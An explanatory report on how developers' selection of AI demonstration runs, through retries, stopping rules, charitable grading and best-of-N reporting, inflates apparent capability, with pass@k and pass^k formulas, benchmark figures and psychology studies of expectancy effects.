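# How Developers' Sincere Expectations Bias the Selection of AI Capability Demonstrations

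## What does a capability demonstration claim?

A capability demonstration is any output, run, video or score that someone shows as evidence of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most public demonstrations come from the companies that build the systems, and those companies usually decide which results to release. Their choices can make a system look better than it is, even when the people choosing believe what they publish. Someone who is sure that a capability exists can easily justify rerunning a failed test and showing the run that worked.

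On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The conjecture held that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Alpöge's post gave a three-dimensional counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Alpöge thanked a colleague, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem, and thanked the model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final.

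Checking the map takes only algebra. For instance, it sends both (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew more than 20 million views.

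Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture for four decades, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge got the map, apart from the use of AI. Three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had urged Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, then still open. A footnote added that a similarly encouraging prompt lay behind the Jacobian result. This disclosure is partial, and the formula itself doesn't show whether Fable produced it on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

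In this report, an attempt is one run of a system on one task, whether or not anyone reports it. The denominator is the total number of attempts, or of tasks tried, from which the reported successes came. The selection rule is the rule a developer uses to decide which attempts to show. Most selection rules are unwritten, and many amount to showing the attempt that worked.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

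The denominator matters mainly because language models usually do not give the same answer every time they receive the same prompt. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the text. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

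Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee repeatable results. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The responses differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which of two closely matched tokens the model picks. When the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

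Agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, have more points at which one run can diverge from another. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop-computer tasks. Even without randomness in token choice, a small model called UI-TARS-1.5 completed 29% of tasks in an average run but only 20.5% in all three runs.

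A demonstration's result also depends on the harness, the code around a model that gives it tools, repeats calls and selects or checks outputs. Two people using the same model can in effect test different systems if one harness stops at the first answer and the other generates several and keeps the best. A harness also makes it unclear what counts as an attempt, because the work of many model instances can look like a single run from outside. Anthropic's work on the Riemann problem involved 60 subagents, separate instances of the model working on parts of the job, and 30 of them tried and failed to develop new ideas.

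### Three claims in one output

A viewer can take one success to mean any of three things, each needing different evidence: that the system did the task once, that it does the task at some rate, or that it would do the task for the viewer too.

The existence claim is that a system has done something at least once. One genuine output is enough to make it true, however many times the system failed. The Jacobian map supports such a claim about as well as anything could. The claim requires both that the output is correct and that the system produced it. Isabelle settles whether the output is correct, but outsiders depend on Alpöge's and Anthropic's account for whether the system produced it and how much of the work people did.

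A reliability claim is that a system does something at a stated rate under stated conditions. Supporting it requires repeated attempts, all of them counted. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues show how much the two claims can differ. They ran the model GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and succeeded all ten times on about 36%. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A developer who chose one run per task to publish could therefore show real recordings of success on about 78% of the tasks.

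Researchers who define "capability" tend to mean something closer to reliable success than to a single success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if a model's average score over a range of queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats capability as a regularity across many observations, which no single sample can establish. By either definition, one success is at best weak evidence of a capability. That standard seems too strict for proving a theorem, where one success is enough, but about right for an assistant that handles someone's email every day.

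Consistency is also separate from competence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. A reliability claim therefore has to include the success rate as well as consistency. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which is a reason not to infer reliability from an impressive demonstration of capability.

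The third reading, the transfer claim, is that the result would carry over to other users and other tasks. Even a perfectly measured success rate doesn't establish this, since users phrase requests differently and have different files on their screens. Rabanser and colleagues therefore test whether an agent performs equally well with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", or when a database returns its columns in another order. The effect of such changes varies. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%, while the share for Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

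Transfer also requires that the user get the same system. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), independent testers could not readily tell whether a given answer came from Fable or from a weaker model served under its name. Anthropic's safety filters screened each prompt. The service refused some flagged prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

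### Where selection enters

A developer makes a series of choices between thinking of a demonstration and publishing it, and any of them can depend on how earlier results looked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty such choices for behavioural experiments that use AI models in place of human subjects. Most of them also apply to capability demonstrations.

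Developers choose which tasks to report. A developer may give a model a dozen problems and write about only the one it solved, so the missing denominator is the number of tasks tried rather than the number of runs. Developers also choose the model version. Companies keep several in house, and the one behind a striking result may not be on sale. For example, the progress that Anthropic reported on the Riemann problem came from an unreleased research version of Claude.

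Someone then has to write the prompt, and usually rewrites it after seeing the output. Their knowledge of the grading can influence the wording. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reworded the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the automatic grader would check, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Developers who know exactly what a good result looks like may well write such clearer instructions without noticing, while someone unfamiliar with the task would not.

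Results also depend on settings such as temperature, the time or computing budget, and whether the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the model scored 88.7% with written-out reasoning and 87.2% under the method OpenAI had used for the rival models. OpenAI headlined the higher figure and mentioned the method in a caption.

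Of the choices behind a demonstration, outsiders ask most about the number of attempts, which depends on when the developer decides to stop. People tend to stop when the output looks right and to look for explanations when it doesn't. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* warns against reading much into one failed item, since the cause may be an unlucky generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. This advice is sound, but anyone who already believes that the model can do the task can use it to excuse failures, and few people search as hard for reasons to discount a success.

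Human help is harder to count. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts that Anthropic researchers used when Claude Mythos found mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. One researcher remarks that the models assume the problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting", and then repeatedly turns down proposals to change the target. The flaws were real, so the researcher's confidence was justified, but the success belonged to a model together with a person who kept it working on the original target. Feedback can make a large difference. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let Kimi 2.5 retry failed tasks up to five times, with a simulated user giving hints based on the grader's signals, its average success rate rose from 51% to 73%.

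Grading comes next. A proof checker doesn't rely on taste, but a person judging an essay or a video can decide what counts as a success after seeing it. Finally, the developer chooses which scores, clips and conditions to publish. Chan notes that the GPT-4o announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had earlier reported for Claude 3, and wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four.

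Small choices in a study's design can lead to very different results. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it, and combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for excluding data. This gave 2,430 defensible versions of the study. Some showed the reverse of the human effect, some showed no effect, and some showed an effect well beyond the human range. Anchoring is a behavioural quirk and not a skill, so the spread need not be as large for capability demonstrations. But a researcher could have published almost any of these results without fabricating data. Each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher could easily try many versions, and most of the discarded ones would never be reported.

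### Sincere selection, careless reporting and staged deception

Suppose three developers each run a software agent twenty times, see it book a trip twice, and publish the same recording of a success. The first is engaged in sincere selection, because she is convinced that the agent can book trips, blames the eighteen failures on a slow website and clumsy early prompts, and considers the recording a fair picture. The second is engaged in careless reporting, because he kept no count, has no firm view of how often the agent works, and writes a caption implying that it always does. The third is engaged in staged deception, because she knows that the agent nearly always fails and publishes the recording to convince investors otherwise. Staged deception can also involve faking the demonstration itself, for example with an employee secretly at the keyboard.

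"Cherry-picking", or showing favourable attempts as if they were typical, covers all three cases. The recording is the same in each, and only what the developers knew and believed differs. A complete log would show the two successes in twenty attempts, which is most of what a buyer needs to know, but finding out which developer made the recording would require notes or messages from the time. The categories also overlap, because a developer who never asks whether the eighteen failures mean anything is both sincere and careless.

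Outsiders are often too quick to suspect deception. Chan, whose article is harsh on AI companies, grants that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a model performs. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had both models' scores. Chan thought Anthropic's choice of figures was reasonable enough, and Anthropic's report included a footnote about higher GPT-4 results. Vaccaro similarly says that a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one has not necessarily done anything wrong, though readers still need to know about the other fourteen.

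Rules against lying do little about sincere selection. The first developer would honestly answer yes if asked whether the recording is genuine and whether the agent can really book trips. One way to measure how much sincere belief distorts what the public sees is the gap between the success rate a reasonable viewer would infer from what a developer shows and the rate across all attempts. The trip-booking agent succeeds in one of every ten attempts.

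## How much does reporting the best attempt inflate a result?

Even with a success rate of 10%, the trip-booking agent has about an 88% chance of producing at least one publishable success in twenty attempts. Call the chance of success on a single attempt p, so that an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

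pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The name comes from research on models that write code, where a program passes if it gets through a set of tests.

| Attempts (k) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a developer needs 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of at least one success and 59 for a 95% chance. Reporting the best attempt inflates low success rates proportionally more than high ones. With ten attempts, a 1% success rate rises almost tenfold, but a 90% rate can rise by at most a ninth, however many attempts the developer makes.

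*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 handwritten programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one success. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of score, called pass@k, measures the output that an oracle would pick if it already knew the tests. Without the oracle, most of the gain disappears. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests chose among 100 outputs, but only 44.5% when the researchers chose the output with the highest average probability per token. A developer who watches twenty recordings and publishes the good one is acting as the oracle, so the recording doesn't show how often a customer who asks once will succeed.

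### When attempts are correlated

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose that the travel website blocks the agent on half of all days, and that on the other days the agent succeeds one time in five. Its overall success rate is still 10%, but a developer who makes all twenty attempts on one day has only about a 49% chance of a success, because every attempt fails on a blocked day. Positive correlation between attempts lowers the chance of at least one success and raises the chance that every attempt succeeds. If every attempt must give the same result, pass@k stays at p for any k.

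Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance of at least one success. A developer who studies each failure and adjusts the instructions may increase p from one attempt to the next. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), where pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed.

In benchmark results, correlation comes largely from differences in difficulty between tasks. Chen and colleagues show three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts at each, Codex would almost certainly solve the two easier problems but would solve the hardest only 39% of the time. Putting the average probability, 36%, into the formula with k = 100 gives near-certain success, which is wrong for the hardest problem.

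*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because a small share of them had tiny success probabilities and stayed unsolved even after very many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every fault had carried the same 15.9% chance, twenty attempts would have fixed 97% of them. A reader therefore can't convert an average score into a best-of-k score, or the reverse, without knowing how success rates vary across the tasks.

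Reporting the best attempt can inflate one model's result much more than another's, even when their average success rates are nearly the same. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models twenty times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, compared with 71.0% for Astra. But Astra succeeded all twenty times on 231 tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 68. A developer who published only the best run for each task could make Kimi-K3 look more than twenty points better, although Astra is a much safer choice for someone who needs the same job done every day.

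Experimenters have to work to keep attempts independent. Li and colleagues reset the database before every run because records left over from one attempt could help or hinder the next. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the cruder mistake of counting each test case run on a single program as a separate attempt in the formula.

### Estimating pass@k from a log

Nobody knows p exactly. What a careful developer has is a log of n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from such a log as

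1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k logged attempts that contain only failures. For a whole benchmark, they average the result over the tasks.

The trip-booking agent's log has n = 20 attempts and c = 2 successes. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible sets of five attempts, and C(18, 5) = 8,568 of them contain only failures. Five attempts would therefore all fail about 55% of the time, so pass@5 is about 45%.

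Putting the observed rate of 10% straight into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the log with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Their estimator draws without replacement. Any k different entries picked at random from a log of independent attempts are k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the estimate is right on average. The first method's error shrinks as the log grows, so a laboratory that ran more attempts would appear to have a better model, and the error doesn't quite vanish even when n is more than five times k. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate results for values of k up to 100.

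Both methods assume that the developer fixed n in advance. A developer who stops at the first success always ends with c = 1, and c/n is too high on average even if she counts every attempt. If the true success rate is p, the average of c/n under that rule is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is nearly 16% when p is 5%. The exaggeration comes from the lucky cases in which the first or second attempt works and the developer records a rate of 100% or 50%.

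### Success every time

If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k, which researchers write as pass^k. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding on all of five attempts and a 12% chance of succeeding on all of twenty. From a log of n attempts with c successes, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). For the trip-booking agent, the estimate of pass^2 is 1/190, or about 0.5%, while pass@2 is about 19%.

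In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, and calculated both measures for five attempts. The table compares two of their agents with two more models from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Source | k | At least one success | Average attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
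| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 79.1% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 89.3% | 51.7% | 7.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |

The last column depends on how the researchers calculate it. For the rows from Li and colleagues, it counts only tasks on which all twenty attempts succeeded. Their headline figure for Qwen3.8-27B is higher, at 10.9%, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task the model solved nineteen times out of twenty then adds 0.36 of a success instead of none. They knew this method was biased but chose it because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it can't separate weak models from one another.

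Other recent benchmarks show gaps of similar size. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores were two to three times as high when agents needed only one success in three attempts as when they needed three. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 59% for an average attempt and 33% for five successes in a row. If all 20 tasks had been equally hard, the second score would have been about 7% (0.59^5), so the model must be highly dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

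*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, states that even an unbiased estimate of repeated success is a forecast only if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, for a given task and a fixed setup. In its results, choosing between the Grok and Opus models by their best attempts would favor the less dependable one. With eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, the Grok model succeeded at least once on 20 tasks but every time on only one, while the Opus model succeeded at least once on 17 and every time on six.

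### The best of many scores

Selection inflates scores as well as successes. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark N times with the same system, and each score equals the system's true average plus random, normally distributed noise. The best score lies below some value x only if all N scores do, which happens with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single score lies below x. Averaging over this distribution gives an expected best score that is 0.56 standard deviations above the true average for two runs, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the early repeats, and going from twenty runs to a hundred adds only about 0.6 standard deviations.

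Real benchmark scores fit the theory well. Across the twelve configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. In one setup, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The expected best of ten such runs is about 26.1%, and the observed best was 26.4%. With twenty runs, the expected inflation would be about 2.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues note that published improvements of two or three points may be just noise.

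A fresh run of the winner usually scores lower because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. The new run's noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so its expected score is the true average. If the published score was the best of 20 runs, a 21st run under the same conditions has only a 1 in 21 chance of beating it, since each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the highest. A buyer who gets a lower score than advertised needn't conclude that the developer cheated or that the model has changed.

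A result chosen for being the best tends to exceed its own true average, an effect called the winner's curse. It applies equally when the candidates are different prompts, settings or models. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, recalculated their simulations and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

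Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the noise in each measurement is just as large. The best observed score will be about 4 points above the average prompt's. Half of that lead will come from the prompt being better, and half from luck. If the standard deviation of the true scores were three times that of the noise, only a tenth of the lead would be luck. Trying many prompts can therefore lead to a better system, but it is a mistake to report the winning prompt's score from the same data used to pick it.

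Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured that mistake with eleven models, two automatic prompt-search methods, and questions in mathematics and law. When the best candidate was scored on the same questions used to select it, its score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the method. Part of that difference arises because they compared this score with the expected score of a rule that spreads its choice over the candidates instead of always taking the top one. For mathematics with random search, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases. In their simulations, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates searched.

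Noise also comes from the choice of tasks. A model can do well because a benchmark happens to contain questions that suit it, and rerunning it on the same questions will not expose that. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, split the tasks of 14 benchmarks at random, picked the leading model on one half and scored it on the other. Its score was about 2.4 points lower on the second half. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks as either half, so the inflation is smaller. For SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that the two tied leaders' 79.2% should be 78.3%. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

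If an easy set of tasks raises every candidate's score by the same amount, it gives none of them an advantage. When the noise in any two candidates' scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent noise, or half as much at ρ = 0.75. An estimate based only on the number of candidates therefore overstates the inflation when they are near-copies that succeed and fail on the same tasks.

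### What one success tells a reader

If the claim is only that a model can do something at least once, the number of attempts hardly matters as long as the check is sound. If the check is imperfect, repeated attempts can produce false successes. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of bad outputs has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100 bad outputs.

For a reliability claim, the number of attempts can change the evidence completely. Take a reader who wants to know whether a system works half the time or only one time in fifty. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the chance of seeing what she saw if p = 50% and the chance of seeing it if p = 2%. If the published success was the only attempt, the ratio is 0.50/0.02, or 25 to 1. If the developer made k attempts and published a success because at least one of them worked, the ratio is

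(1 − 0.5^k) / (1 − 0.98^k)

| Attempts behind the shown success | Evidence for p = 50% over p = 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 5 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 3 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.15 to 1 |

A reader who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should be 96% confident in the higher one if the developer made a single attempt and it succeeded, but only 54% confident if the success was the best of 100 attempts. Even ten independent demonstrations, each the best of 100 attempts, favour the higher rate by only about 4 to 1, which is much weaker evidence than one success from a single attempt.

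These figures apply when the reader learns only that at least one attempt succeeded. A log of all the attempts behind the same recording can reverse the conclusion. If the developer says she stopped at the first success, on the tenth attempt, the evidence favours p = 2% over p = 50% by about 17 to 1, because a system that works half the time would rarely fail nine times in a row.

Readers usually don't know k and have to average over the possibilities. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the developer planned a single attempt, and gives a 10% chance that the developer planned 100 and would publish any success. At p = 50%, the chance that she sees a success is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 55%. At p = 2%, it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.87, or about 10.5%. A published success therefore favors p = 50% over p = 2% by about 5 to 1, instead of the 25 to 1 it would if she were certain of a single attempt. The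 ratio falls this far because, if the system is weak, most published successes come from developers who planned 100 attempts. If she considers one attempt and 100 equally likely, the ratio is only 1.7 to 1.

If the developer disclosed the number of attempts and successes, the reader could put bounds on p. Without those counts, she has to guess how many attempts the developer made. The number may be large when each run takes little effort, and a system that works on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand. A developer confident enough to keep trying until something works will eventually get a success at either rate. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 1, and the recording shows only that p is not zero.

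## Why do honest researchers favour the results they expect?

A developer who expects success can produce a flattering record without planning to, through small decisions about which runs count. She could defend each of these decisions to a colleague. Psychologists use the term expectancy effect for the way a researcher's expectations influence what she elicits, records or reports. In AI work, it can operate through four habits: people retry failures but not successes, stop working when the output looks right, read ambiguous outputs charitably, and remember early failures as part of the setup.

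### Retrying only the failures

Take an agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and a developer who tests it on 100 tasks. When it fails, she blames a slow server or a badly worded prompt and gives the task up to two more tries. When it succeeds, she accepts the result and moves on. On average she gets 30 successes in the first round, 21 in the second and about 15 in the third, so she records a success rate of about 66%:

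1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The agent made 219 attempts on average, and 30% of them succeeded. She has measured pass@3 and called it a success rate. The table shows what she would record at other true success rates, and what she would record if she found an excuse to retry only half of the failures, again with at most two extra tries per task.

| True success rate | Recorded rate, half of failures retried | Recorded rate, every failure retried |
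|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 27% |
| 30% | 44% | 66% |
| 50% | 66% | 88% |
| 80% | 89% | 99% |

A developer can legitimately exclude some failures. If one attempt in ten fails because the harness crashed, leaving those attempts out raises the success rate from 30% to 33% (0.30/0.90), which is still far below 66%.

Even without retries, checking only the failures raises a score. Suppose grading software wrongly fails one in ten good outputs and wrongly passes one in ten bad ones. If 30 of 100 outputs are good, the software passes 27 of them along with 7 bad ones, for a score of 34%. A developer who rechecks only the failures finds the three good outputs that the software missed and raises the score to 37%, though checking everything would have given 30%. The practice feels like diligence because each correction she made was right. A sceptic who rechecks only the successes would remove the 7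 bad outputs and get 27%, which is too low.

Experiments show that people scrutinise evidence unequally. Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had students test their own saliva with a paper strip, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test.

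Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted, so the same method seemed sound or flawed depending on whether its finding matched the participant's view.

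Working scientists behave similarly, though often with better reason. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, studied discussions at molecular biology laboratory meetings. More than half of the results discussed were unexpected, and the scientists first attributed most of those to a fault in the method. They took an unexpected result more seriously once it recurred. This is sensible in a laboratory where methods often go wrong. It works less well for a developer who changes the prompt after every failure, because she can treat each new failure as the first of its kind.

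### Stopping when the output looks right

Some bugs in test code raise scores and others lower them. A developer who expects 60% and sees 45% will look for a bug, but if she sees 62%, she is less likely to look. Over many tests, she removes the bugs that hid successes and keeps those that created false ones.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices that a researcher can make after seeing how they affect the result. They measured how often these choices produce false positives by simulating experiments with no real effect, where a standard statistical test should find one only 5% of the time. If the researcher tested 20 people per group, looked at the result, and added 10 more per group when it was not significant, the false-positive rate rose to 7.7%. Freedom to choose between two related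 outcome measures, or to report their average, raised it to 9.5%. With four such freedoms combined, it reached 60.7%.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment with 20 students in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make people almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant result. The researchers had not invented any data. They had recorded many more things than they reported, checked the results as the students came in, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. The paper's numbers apply to significance tests and do not carry over directly to an agent's success rate, but the experiment shows that a series of ordinary decisions can produce an impossible result when nobody has to disclose them.

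Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis. She looks at the data, chooses the analysis that seems most sensible, and gets a significant result. With different data, she would have chosen a different analysis, and that one might have been significant too. Because she ran only one, she can truthfully deny having fished for a result, but the false-positive rate still depends on all the analyses she might have run if the data had been different.

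A developer faces the same choices when she decides what counts as success. If the trip-booking agent finds the right flight but the wrong hotel, she counts the run because the flight was the hard part. Had it found the right hotel but the wrong flight, she might have counted the run because the hotel website was difficult. If the agent gets the flight, the hotel and the price right 30% of the time each, independently, it gets at least one of them right 66% of the time. That is the same as the success rate with two retries at 30% per attempt, although she ran each task only once.

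Gelman and Loken's point has less force when the developer fixed the task and the criterion beforehand. If a reader knows that the first attempt met a criterion set in advance, the fact that she would have retried after a failure doesn't change the strength of that evidence.

### Charitable grading and forgotten failures

Medical researchers have measured how much knowing the hoped-for answer can affect a judgement. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcomes, but only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured as an odds ratio. This bias is the usual argument for blind grading. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, as do essays, designs and videos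 made by AI.

The last habit is deciding afterwards which runs count. Almost every demonstration begins with runs that fail for dull reasons, such as a missing password, and nobody thinks a developer should report those. But she usually draws the line between setup and testing later, and the first success is a natural place to draw it. All the earlier failures then count as setup. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 30% and she logs five attempts, starting with the first one that worked. The log will show a 44% success rate on average, because it contains one guaranteed success and four ordinary attempts. If she really did repair something, a new count is reasonable, but it should start with the next attempt, not with the success that convinced her the repair had worked.

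Memory makes it easier for honest researchers to favour the results they expect. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. A developer whose agent finally works may similarly remember having been close to success all along. She could check this against a log written at the time, if she kept one.

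### Rosenthal's rats, and the dispute about them

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal did more than anyone to make expectancy effects a subject of research. In the best-known experiment, Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, asked students to teach rats to run a maze. By Rosenthal's later account, 12 students each had five rats, all of the same strain. Six students believed their rats had been bred to run mazes well, and six believed theirs had been bred to run them poorly. Over five days, the supposedly bright rats averaged 2.3 correct runs a day and the supposedly dull ones 1.5. The "dull" rats refused to leave the starting point on 29% of trials, compared with 11% for the "bright" ones.

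*On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) reviewed this and related work. Students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently, so the animals may really have learned better. When Rosenthal's team revealed the trick at the end of one rat experiment, the students who had trained "dull" rats found it interesting that the others had been fooled, but insisted that their own rat was obviously dull.

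In other studies, experimenters asked volunteers to rate how successful the people in photographs looked, from −10 to +10. Rosenthal's team told some experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and others to expect about −5. All of them read out identical instructions. In three experiments, with 30 experimenters and about 375 volunteers, every experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones. In another experiment, the first two volunteers were accomplices who gave either the expected answers or the opposite. Experimenters who got the expected answers early also got ratings from the genuine volunteers that fit their expectations better. A lucky first run may similarly affect how a developer treats later runs.

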